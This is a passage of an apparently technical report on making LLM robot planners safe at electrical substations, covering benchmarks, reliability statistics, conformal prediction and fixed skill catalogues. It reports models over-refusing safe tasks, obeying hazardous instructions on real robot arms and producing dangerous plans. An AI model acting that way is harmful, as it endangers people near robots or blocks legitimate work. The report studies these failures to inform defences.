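| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.9% | 64.7% | 18.0% |

The first column is less alarming than it looks because it includes unnecessary safeguards as well as refusals and questions, and a robot that takes excessive care when reading a gauge still reads it. People also disagree about some of these judgements, but far too rarely to explain error rates above 40%. When three further experts labelled a sample, their majority matched the benchmark's answer in 94% of the single-frame tasks.

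The small Qwen model had the opposite problem, and further training only partly solved it. After training on examples from the same project, it restricted 17.4% of the safe single-frame tasks and wrongly went ahead in 7.0% of the others. In tasks that showed a job over several frames, it never wrongly went ahead, but it restricted 71.9% of the safe ones, up from 47.4%. A builder who adjusts a planner to reduce one error therefore needs to remeasure the other, on more than one kind of task.

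### Dangerous plans for harmless requests

Refusal tests miss planners that accept a reasonable request and carry it out dangerously. For example, if someone says, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby," a planner could put the knife on the table, which satisfies the request but leaves the knife within the child's reach. Putting it in a drawer is safe.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,279 tasks of this kind in a formal planning language for *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Each task contains a rule stating which action is dangerous in which state. The planner's input includes the fact that a child is near the table but not the rule. A program then runs the plan step by step and records whether it reaches the goal and whether it triggers the danger.

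In a test of 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks, Gemini 3 Pro failed to find a working plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for just over 28%. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting did best, with 81.4% of its working plans safe, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If F is the share of tasks with a working plan and SI the share in which the model avoids the danger, whether or not its plan works, then the share S of plans that are both working and safe is close to

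S ≈ F × SI.

For Gemini 3 Pro, 0.996 × 0.716 gives 71.3%. Among 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, F ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while SI stayed between 38% and 57%. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

These rates overstate the danger in ordinary work, because the models date from 2025 and the researchers selected tasks that a panel of models had found difficult. But the problem persists in newer models. In the EmbodiSafety tasks that unfold over several frames and need safeguards, even when GPT-6 Astra had identified the hazard and chosen the right type of response, its proposed action failed 27.1% of the time.

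Another result suggests that a real skill list could make plans less safe. In most of the tasks, nearly every available action was necessary for the goal. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the share of safe plans fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. For GPT-5 mini it fell by 22.9 points, although the model still found working plans almost every time. Most of the substation robot's ten skills are irrelevant to any given request, and a real robot may have many more. Listing them all prevents the planner from inventing skills, but may also make it more likely to miss hazards.

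### Frontier models controlling real arms

In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) let six recent models control a two-armed robot and gave each model four hazardous instructions, 20 times each. The models could end a trial by calling a tool for giving up. One instruction amounted to stabbing a baby doll, and four of the six models refused it in most trials. The others were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver into a toaster, and a lithium power bank into a pot of water. No model refused any of these three more than once in 20 trials.

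The wording made some of the hazards harder to recognise, such as when the instruction called the power bank "the black brick". It is unclear from the results whether a model failed to identify the object or identified it and obeyed anyway. A developer needs to know which happened to fix the problem, but the danger to someone standing next to the robot is much the same either way. Many substation hazards are less visible than a power bank, since a loaded line looks the same as a dead one.

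Three of these models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) accepted almost no harmful single-frame tasks in EmbodiSafety. The harm may have been more obvious in those tasks. The format may also have mattered, because EmbodiSafety requires an explicit decision to proceed or refuse, whereas a model controlling the arms can start moving without one. The second explanation fits the earlier robot-arm experiment, in which a model declined hazardous tasks only when researchers asked it first. An assessor should therefore give little weight to refusal scores from written decisions unless the robot makes the same explicit decision before every job.

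Planners were already poor at refusing hazardous instructions in 2024. In SafeAgentBench, a test from that year set in simulated homes, they rejected only 5 to 10% of such instructions, according to the review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Planners have since become better able to carry the instructions out. In the Inspect Robots tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on four ordinary manipulation tasks. Leet and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra's unsafe movements damaged the robot and eventually stopped the tests.

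### Which errors matter most at an infrastructure site

Misrouting is the most serious of the four errors for everyday work at a substation. Staff ask questions and request readings all day without expecting these harmless requests to move equipment, and the resulting function call looks normal. If they give 50 instructions a day and the planner picks the wrong skill for 8% of them, a typical figure for the large models in the dispatch study, it makes four wrong choices a day. If one in 100 of those choices ended in operate_switch, the robot would try to move a switch about 15 times a year without anyone requesting it.

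The one-in-100 figure is an assumption, and none of these studies measures the actual rate. A builder could measure it by tabulating requested skills against chosen skills, and could publish the table. The most important figure would be the share of requests for other skills that end in operate_switch. The table should also cover objects, because a robot that inspects switch 4 and reports the result as switch 3's could send a worker to live equipment.

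Missed refusals are the next most important error. They are probably less frequent, since most instructions at a well-run site are legitimate, but the tests with real robot arms give little reason to expect a planner to refuse an instruction that isn't. False refusals mostly cause delays, except for the few that block an instruction to remove a hazard. Invented skills matter least, because an ordinary program can reject any skill name that is not on the list.

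### What the benchmarks leave out

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* points out that safety tests for robot planners are still concentrated in household simulators. EmbodiSafety includes industrial scenes, but a video generator produced them. None of the tests described here uses site-specific language. An engineer might say "rack out one", meaning "withdraw breaker 1 from its housing", or "put earths on bay 3", meaning "connect the dead conductors to the ground so that they cannot become live". Crews also use local nicknames and old equipment numbers, which a model could not have learned from public text.

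These studies also report no results for speech over a noisy radio, for strong accents, or for people wearing respirators. If speech recognition transcribed 95% of instructions correctly and the planner routed 92% of those correctly, about 87% of instructions would be both transcribed and routed correctly. Radio speech tends to be clipped, and a missing word may be the one that distinguishes a question from a command.

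Some developers test whether a planner involves a person when it should. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether its robot model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. This is close to the companion property, although a score's relevance to a site would still depend on how closely the test tasks resemble the work there.

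Very few studies have tested route instructions in emergencies. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) described a building on fire to five language models and asked which of four directions to take. In the easy version, all five always chose the exit. In the hard version, which also mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit in all 100 runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 67. It directed people to the documents in 32 runs and to a server room in one.

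These models are now old, but the result is still useful to anyone who maintains a planner. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so an upgrade can make a model worse in an emergency even if it improves elsewhere. All 100 runs used the same description of the fire, so they measure only how much a model's answer varies for one wording. A model that passes all 100 could still fail when someone describes the fire differently.

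Nobody has published a comparable test for urgent spoken instructions such as "Kill the power to bay 3, Tom's on the line!" A site could write its own from radio recordings, incident reports and drills, and have different people speak each instruction under realistic noise. It would need to keep the test instructions out of the planner's prompt and training data, or the planner could score well on familiar sentences and still fail on new ones.

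## Statistical guarantees from tests and prediction sets

A site that writes its own test instructions must still decide how many it needs and what it can conclude if the robot passes them all. The calculation is simple, but it assumes conditions that a robot taking ordinary spoken requests only partly meets. Conformal prediction, a newer technique, uses related mathematics to decide when the robot should stop and ask a person.

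### How many error-free tests are enough

Suppose a planner gets a fraction p of instructions wrong. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A planner with an error rate of 1% would pass 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence of anything better. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough tests that a planner with rate p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

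(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, this is close to 3/p.

| Error rate below | Error-free tests at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence | Level whose per-demand target this meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | SIL 3 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | SIL 4 |

If a model had handled all 483 utterances in the Astribot dispatch study without an error, the result would have shown with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 0.6%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/483) is 0.0062. Some bad planners will still pass a test at this confidence level. If a supplier tests twenty planners, each with an error rate of exactly 1%, on 299 instructions apiece, it can expect one to pass without an error.

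Testers who allow for one error need more tests, about 4,740 to support an error rate below 0.1%, and they must choose that plan before they start. Present planners make far more than one error in 4,740 tests, so a builder could hardly pass if every mistake counted. But the calculation works for any kind of error that testers define in advance. At the substation, the sensible error to count is a request that ends in an operate_switch call that nobody asked for.

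### The classic argument against testing alone

The numbers in the table look manageable. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, but part 7 states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Statistical testing becomes difficult when a function has to work continuously or very often. According to Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the SIL 2 limit, requires three million failure-free hours. A single device would take 342 years to accumulate those hours.

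Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly verify aircraft-grade reliability targets. If a system may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers who run one copy until it fails should expect to wait 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't make it feasible either. When Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of this process to six programs, the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

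Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from the other direction. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure should believe that it will survive a further time t with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a year without a misrouted switch command gives only even odds of another such year. That is far too weak to show that the substation meets its limit of one arc accident in 1,000 years. An observer can justify a stronger claim only by starting with strong prior beliefs, which need their own evidence.

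If the planner were the only safeguard against an arc, that limit would allow it to misroute only one question about switch 3 in 1,000 years. At ten questions a day, staff would ask 3.65 million in that time. Supporting a claim of that error rate would take about 10.9 million error-free tests.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs fast. At a tenth of a second per test, their expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second to 1.32 years for one that receives one a day. They warn that few real-time systems qualify, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. An LLM planner fits the exception quite well. It receives perhaps 50 instructions a day, and at four seconds a test, a hundred copies running in parallel would finish 10.9 million tests in about five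 days.

Obtaining instructions and grading answers then take most of the time. At half a minute each, grading the answers would take one person about 50 years of full-time work, and one substation would need 600 years to produce that many real instructions. A builder could have another LLM write the instructions and a third grade the answers, but the claim would then depend on how reliable the grader is. If the grader misinterprets a phrase in the same way as the planner, it will pass the resulting wrong answers, however many tests the builder runs. Looking back on their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed more generally that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt had moved to the test equipment and the program that judges the answers.

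They also objected to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. For a substation planner, the supply of real instructions probably sets the limit. At 50 a day, a site could collect the 2,995 instructions needed to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1% in two months, but would need about 20 months to collect the 29,956 needed for 0.01%. Claims of much lower rates would have to rest on other evidence.

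### What the test instructions have to be like

The calculation assumes that each test is an independent draw from the instructions the robot will receive. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in service must be identical to the mix in the test. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a certain combination of inputs. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating record because they seem irrelevant. If a customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the program fails repeatedly, even though the record matches the customer's use in every other respect.

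The mix of language instructions can change during routine work. For example, a planner might err on 0.01% of instructions about gauges and 2% of instructions about switches. On ordinary days, when 1% of instructions concern switches, its overall error rate is 0.03%. During a maintenance outage, when 30% do, the rate is 0.6%, twenty times higher, even though the planner hasn't changed. Instructions that developers invent have an unknown mix, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them.

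Rewordings cause a different problem. A tester who needs 300 instructions might take 30 real ones and have an LLM phrase each in ten ways. If the planner doesn't know that "rack out" means withdrawing a breaker, it will probably fail on most of the versions that contain the phrase, and if it does know, it will probably pass them. In the extreme case, where all ten versions always pass or fail together, the tester has 30 independent tests and can support an error rate below 9.5%, not 1%. If the results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are worth roughly

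300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent ones, which supports about 5%. Paraphrases are still an excellent way to find errors. They just shouldn't count as separate tests.

A planner's memory between instructions also affects what tests can show. The Korean nuclear planner's input includes the outcome of its previous action, so its answer depends on more than the latest instruction. Testing a thousand single instructions, each with an empty history, therefore gives poor evidence about how a planner will handle the fourth request in a conversation. For software that returns to a known starting state at intervals, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between two resets as one long input. Under this approach, one test of a planner is a whole job, from a cleared history to the final report.

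These guarantees also require testers to detect every failure. That is easy when the robot's arm reaches for the wrong switch, but much harder when the robot inspects switch 4 and reports the result as switch 3's.

### What a model update does to the evidence

Littlewood and Strigini considered the mildest kind of update, a repair of a single fault, and found no upper limit to the harm a bad repair could do. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. Updating an LLM changes far more than such a repair, and revising a prompt or adding a skill may too.

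A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance about its next update. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If eight updates in a row have kept a planner within its limit, this formula gives a 90% probability that the ninth will too, which is too low to justify skipping the test.

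The operator can test the new model overnight on the same recorded instructions. But once a developer has read the failures and adjusted the prompt to fix them, a clean result on those instructions is little evidence that the planner will handle others correctly. The operator then has to collect new instructions, at a rate of 50 a day.

### How conformal prediction works

Testing measures a planner's error rate without lowering it. Conformal prediction lowers it by having the robot ask for help, at a rate calculated to keep errors under a chosen limit e. Ren, Dixit and colleagues first applied it to language-based robot planning in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), with a system called KnowNo. In the substation example, the options are the robot's ten skills.

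An engineer first collects N past instructions, the *calibration examples*, and labels each with the correct skill. The LLM receives each instruction as a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to every skill. The example's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct skill. A score of 0.03 means that the LLM gave the correct skill a probability of 97%, and a score of 0.94 means that it gave the correct skill only 6%.

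Next, a program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − e)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and e = 5%, k is 95. Suppose the 95th score is 0.94. The *threshold* is then 1 − 0.94 = 0.06, and from now on the prediction set for a new instruction contains every skill to which the model gives at least 6%. If the set holds one skill, the robot carries it out. If it holds more, the robot shows the options to a person, who chooses one or stops the job.

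With e = 1%, k is 99, the largest score of all. If that is 0.98, the threshold drops to 2%.

| Instruction | Model's probabilities | Set for e = 5% | Set for e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Read the oil gauge" | read_gauge 99.5%, take_photo 0.5% | read_gauge | read_gauge |
| "Is switch 3 open?" | check_switch 97%, operate_switch 3% | check_switch | check_switch, operate_switch |
| "See to switch 3" | check_switch 55%, operate_switch 41%, take_photo 4% | check_switch, operate_switch | all three |

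At 5%, the robot asks only about the vague third instruction. At 1%, it also asks about a plain question, because the correct skill had a probability of only 2% in one of the 99 calibration examples.

The guarantee is that

P(the correct skill is in the set) ≥ 1 − e.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th-smallest example score, in which case the set contains the correct skill. The guarantee holds even if the LLM is poor, though a poor LLM produces larger sets and more questions.

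### Why 0.1% needs 999 examples

The position k cannot exceed the number of examples, N. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a paper on steering a ball-balancing robot around moving obstacles, states the resulting condition as e ≥ 1/(N + 1). With 99 examples and e = 0.1%, k is 100, but there are only 99 scores. The only valid set then contains all ten skills, so the robot has to ask every time. At this e, the set can exclude a skill only if N is at least 999.

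With exactly 999 examples, the single worst one sets the threshold. One mislabelled or mumbled instruction could push the threshold close to zero and make the robot ask about almost everything.

Even then, the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the probability also averages over all the calibration sets that the site might have collected. The site has only one, which may happen to contain unusually many easy instructions. Ren and colleagues use a stricter version that holds for the actual set with a stated confidence. By their formula, 999 examples with the threshold at the worst score give 95% confidence in an error rate of about 0.3%. To get 0.1% with the same confidence, a site needs 2,995 examples, the same as the number of error-free tests in the earlier table. Conformal prediction doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, but planners that would fail the plain test can use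 it to reach the same error rate by asking for help.

Most jobs take several steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the job. One way to cover a whole job is to divide the error allowance among its steps, but *Safe-Ballbot* notes that this widens the margins. A three-step job with a total error allowance of 0.1% would leave 0.033% for each step and need at least 2,999 examples. KnowNo instead treats each complete job as one example and scores it by its worst step, so the minimum is again 999 jobs.

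### What KnowNo and its successors achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with Google's PaLM 2-L and 400 calibration examples. In one experiment, an arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. The target was 75% correct plans, and the robot reached 76% over 50 trials, against 41% for the same model without help. It asked a question in 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot planned correctly 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, a weaker model, planning success stayed at 87% and the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, as the theory predicts.

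The researchers deliberately made these tasks ambiguous, and the models are now very old, so a current planner at a substation should ask far fewer questions. But the targets were far below anything a safety engineer would accept. Physical task success was even lower, at 74% and 76%, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the robot's grip.

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tried to reduce the help rate by changing how the model is trained. Unlike ordinary training, which doesn't account for prediction sets, their method adds a penalty whenever the set contains both the correct action and another one, so the model learns to tell them apart. They trained a very small model, Gemma3-1B, to move objects around a simulated grid with six actions, and calibrated it on 400 missions.

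| Target | Missions planned correctly | Steps in which the planner asked |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% |

At the 95% target, the same model with ordinary fine-tuning asked in 12.7% of steps, so the special training removed about a quarter of the questions. Without any fine-tuning, it asked every time. The lower rows matter more for safety. Raising the share of correct missions from 97% to 99% multiplied the questions by thirteen, in a toy world with six actions. These results don't show how often a site planner would ask at 99.9%, and 400 missions would be too few to calibrate it at that level.

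When the prediction set is large, a robot has options other than asking a person. In *CovNav* (2026), a robot that searches for objects answers quickly when the set is small and otherwise switches to slower, more careful reasoning. KnowNo's developers later used the size of the set to decide when a robot should explore further before answering a question about its surroundings. At the substation, the robot might identify the intended switch by looking at the number plate, without disturbing anyone. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) can also choose to learn. Its calibration penalises a set that omits any suitable option, so that the robot doesn't guess at a preference the user never stated.

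### Good on average, poor where it matters

The guarantee applies to the average over all instructions, not to each type of instruction. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that coverage may be above the target for easy prompts and below it for hard ones. At the substation, suppose one instruction in a hundred concerns a switch and the rest, such as gauge readings, are always covered. The prediction sets could then miss the correct skill for one in ten switch instructions and still have 99.9% coverage overall.

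An assessor would like a guarantee for each individual instruction. Statisticians have proved that no finite calibration set can provide one without strong assumptions, unless the prediction set contains every option. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), which predicts how a robot will move, compromises by dividing the inputs into groups in advance and calibrating a separate threshold for each. This approach would also suit a planner. A site could put every instruction that mentions a switch or breaker into one group and hold that group separately to a 0.1% error rate.

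That group then needs its own 999 examples. At 50 instructions a day, with one in a hundred concerning a switch, collecting them would take five and a half years. Staff could stage switch requests in drills, but those examples would not come from the same source as the real ones. Measuring the coverage precisely takes even more examples. *CompCPZ* (2026), which calibrates each family of arm movements separately, calculates that 18,445 examples per family are sufficient to know the coverage to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

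### When no option is right, or the helper is wrong

A prediction set can contain only options from a given list of candidates. KnowNo has the LLM write four candidate actions for each step and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". If the first four are all wrong, the fifth is the correct answer, and a person who finds it in the set supplies the right action. The statistical guarantee remains valid with this addition, provided that the calibration examples include cases where the fifth option was correct.

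The planner's list of options must include refusal. If it contains only skills, then when a visitor asks the robot to open switch 3 under load, the prediction set will contain only ways to obey. The calibration examples must also include illegitimate instructions, labelled "refuse", about as often as they occur in operation, which is very rarely at a well-run site.

When the set omits the correct skill, the robot may not ask for help, because a set that contains only operate_switch looks the same whether or not that skill is correct. With e = 0.1% and 50 instructions a day, the set may omit the correct skill once every 20 days, and in some of those cases the robot will not ask.

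Ren and colleagues name two further assumptions. The text that the LLM receives must describe the scene correctly, so the guarantee does not cover a misheard word or a mislabelled bay. The person must also answer the robot's questions correctly. If the robot asks about a fraction h of its instructions and people pick the wrong option in a fraction r of those, the error rate can reach e + h × r. With e = 0.1%, a question for every tenth instruction and one wrong answer in a hundred, it can reach 0.2%, which is double e. At KnowNo's help rates, the person would be the main source of error, and someone who answers dozens of easy questions a day is likely to grow careless.

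### Changed conditions and what the corrections cost

The argument about ranks requires new instructions to come from the same source as the calibration examples, and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this among KnowNo's assumptions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the sources differ. It calibrated 16 older open models on exam questions in one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a target coverage of 90%. Every model fell well short of the target on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly short on more than half.

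Under a milder change, with new objects and a smaller grid, CoFineLLM still planned 98.1% of 80 missions correctly and asked for help in only 6% of steps. The four kinds of task stayed the same, so this test is closer to moving a robot to a new bay than to a change in how instructions are worded.

Several groups have worked on corrections, but each needs something that a site may not have. Lin and colleagues give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts, using a small program trained to tell old prompts from new ones. Coverage improved for all 16 models, most where it had been worst, and the sets grew only modestly. The method needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new setting, which a site could easily record. But the formal guarantee becomes 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two settings, and nobody can measure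 that gap without labels. Weighting also reduces the effective number of calibration examples. If only 100 of 999 resemble the new prompts and share all the weight, the set can't exclude anything for e below about 1%.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) covers cases where the mix of familiar kinds of input changes, as in the maintenance outage. The method estimates the kind of each new input and adjusts the threshold accordingly. The guarantee holds if these estimates are accurate enough on average. It doesn't cover kinds of instruction missing from the calibration examples, such as the first request after a flood.

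A blunter method assumes that conditions can change only so much and widens every set accordingly. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, do this for a vehicle among other moving agents, using a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density, to keep the extra margin small. For language, nobody has proposed a convincing bound on how much engineers' wording might change when they are tired. *ELLIPSE* (2026) shows how much the sets may have to widen. When someone drove a robot erratically on stairs, the coverage of predictions calibrated on clean demonstrations fell far below the 90% target. Recalibrating with more varied data largely restored the coverage, but only by making the prediction sets much larger, which for a planner means asking more questions.

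People also adapt to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) studies a car whose driving changes how pedestrians behave, which invalidates the data used to set the car's safety margin. The method recalibrates after every change in the car's behaviour and adds a margin for the effect of the next one. Substation staff would adapt to a planner in much the same way, by dropping phrases that trigger questions and inventing short ones that don't. The car's margin relies on a mathematical limit to how sharply pedestrians can respond, and there is no such limit on how staff change their slang. This version of the guarantee also needs a lot of data. By its formula, a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million examples.

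For most sites, collecting fresh examples will be simpler than any of these corrections. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step cases in about an hour and a half, so labelling 999 would take under four hours. Gathering them takes 20 days at 50 instructions a day, and a storm that changes what the control room asks for will usually be over by then. Until the examples are collected, a planner held to 0.1% has to ask a person about every instruction, unless the site accepts a weaker guarantee.

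## Restricting the planner to a fixed catalogue of skills

A builder can avoid some of this data collection by restricting the planner to calls from a fixed list. If an ordinary program then decides what happens to each call, an engineer can check that program completely instead of sampling its behaviour. Routing coverage then holds partly by design, but the LLM may still pick a call that the speaker didn't mean.

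### From free text to a closed list

Each skill first needs a description that a program can read. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a standard record for this. For operate_switch, the entries might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | a switch in the site model; "open" or "close" |
| Preconditions | robot standing at that switch; no current in the line; nobody in the bay |
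| Expected result | check_switch returns the requested position |
| Permission | control-room engineer on shift |
| Risk | high |
| Way back | none without a new instruction |
| Where it applies | training yard freely; live substation only with approval |

Next, the builder forces the LLM's output into a *schema*, a formal description of a valid call. Software can do this while the model is writing. It sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the others:

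p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ, with the sum taken over the allowed tokens j.

Restricting the planner to a fixed catalogue prevents it from inventing skills, but it can make the planner choose a valid skill that doesn't match the request, which is worse because the robot can execute it. Suppose someone asks the robot to reset a relay, and the model gives reset_relay 90%, take_photo 6% and operate_switch 4%. If reset_relay is excluded because it isn't in the catalogue, the probabilities rescale to 60% for take_photo and 40% for operate_switch. The schema therefore has to offer "ask" and "refuse" alongside the ten skills, though these options only help if the model chooses one of them.

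The alternative is to check the call after the model has written it. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) does this for a robot arm that pours and moves food. The program checks that the call has the right fields and data types, that numbers such as the tilt angle are within limits, and that every object exists in the current model of the scene. On a site with six switches, the same check would reject a call to open switch 13, but it would miss the silent substitution of switch 3 described earlier.

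Some programs correct a bad value instead of rejecting the call. The function registry in the Korean nuclear trial brings arguments within safe bounds, and the checking layer that Qin and colleagues designed can lower speed or force when people are nearby. This is sensible for quantities but would be dangerous for objects, since a program that changed switch 13 to the nearest valid number would make the same silent substitution as the LLM.

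The system needs a defined outcome for any request that does not fit the catalogue. In the kitchen system, an ambiguous request, such as "pour the coffee into the cup" when two cups are in view, switches the LLM to a mode where it can examine the scene and question the user but cannot call any tool that moves the arm. If the user's answer does not resolve the ambiguity, the task stops.

### Reading the command back

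Before the robot moves a switch, it can state the skill call it will execute and wait for confirmation. Grid staff already do this when the recipient of a switching instruction repeats it and the person who gave it confirms it.

The wording of this *read-back* has to come from the call itself. An ordinary program can turn operate_switch(switch_3, open) into "About to OPEN switch 3 in bay 3. Confirm?" If the LLM wrote the sentence, it might just rephrase the engineer's question even though the call was wrong. A read-back is also the best defence against an unnoticed change from switch 13 to switch 3, if the speaker knows which switch they want.

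In the earlier example of 50 instructions a day, the planner tried to move a switch about 15 times a year without a request. If staff caught nine out of ten wrong read-backs, one or two a year would still get through. That catch rate is a guess, and it was not measured for any of the systems described here. It probably depends on how often the robot asks for confirmation. With 180 genuine switch requests a year, staff would hear about 195 read-backs, and one in 13 would be wrong, which may be enough to keep them listening. If the robot read back all 18,000 instructions a year, staff would learn to say yes without thinking.

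A speaker who is mistaken about the load will also confirm the mistaken instruction, so the read-back can't replace the preconditions or the locking bolt. A "stop" command should skip the read-back.

### What an engineer can check by enumeration

Suppose the site model contains 8 places, 12 gauges, 10 pieces of equipment and 6 switches. Nine of the ten skills then produce 77 possible calls. The tenth, send_report, has no limit on its number of possible calls because its text can be anything. If the builder replaces that text with a fixed form, filled in from the last skill's result and addressed to one of three recipients, send_report adds three calls, for a total of 80.

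If ten yes-or-no facts decide whether a call may go ahead, there are 1,024 states, and 80 possible calls make 81,920 pairs of call and state. The checks that Qin and colleagues simulated take about half a microsecond per request, so a program could go through every pair in well under a second. Because sensors can fail, each fact may also need a third value, "no reading". That raises the number of pairs to 4.7 million and the time to a little over two seconds.

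| Property | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Every call has exactly one outcome (execute, ask or refuse) in every state | all pairs |
| The rules allow every call in at least one state | all pairs |
| The rules never allow a switch to open under load | all pairs, and a correct current reading |
| At least one sentence leads to each call | 80 successful tests |
| Every legitimate sentence leads to a correct call | no complete check exists |

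Checking the second property reveals false refusals caused by the rules themselves. One author might require a worker in the bay to confirm the switch number, while another forbids switching with anyone in the bay. Each rule sounds prudent, but together they prevent the robot from ever operating a switch.

The last two properties look similar, but one example is enough to show that some sentence works, while no number of examples shows that all of them do. The planner's output can be written as

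π(c) = g(f(w, s), s),

where w is the wording, s is the state of the site, f is the LLM's choice of call and g is the program that executes, asks or refuses. Enumeration covers g completely. Nobody can list the inputs to f. If f picks the right skill for 92% of requests, a perfect g cannot turn the other 8% into correct calls. It can only block some of them or send them back as questions.

Jobs with several steps need a more powerful kind of enumeration, because what the robot has already done affects what it may do next. Engineers often write such jobs as a *behaviour tree*, a branching diagram that the robot works through again at every time step, with conditions and actions at the ends of the branches. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding et al., 2026) presents a tool that checks every state such a tree can reach. It checked a tree of 2,055 nodes in between 2 and 154 seconds, depending on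 the kind of rule being checked. The size of the search depends on the variables and their possible values, not on the number of nodes, so extra facts about the site may take longer to check than extra branches.

The tool also found a fault in a recreated version of a published drone controller. While the drone was dealing with a low battery, it could miss that the battery had become critical and fail to land. The original developers had checked their tree too, but their specification didn't include the battery.

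### Results from a kitchen, a swarm and a simulation

Hong and colleagues tested their closed catalogue on four pouring tasks, with ten trials of each. In their full system, the LLM identified the objects and the goal, and a fixed template set the order of steps: pick up, move, pour, put back. They compared this system with a hand-written script and with the same LLM choosing its own order.

| Task | LLM with fixed order | Script | LLM with its own order |
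|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Several sources | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Different materials | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Cluttered scene | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Total out of 40 | 29 | 20 | 19 |

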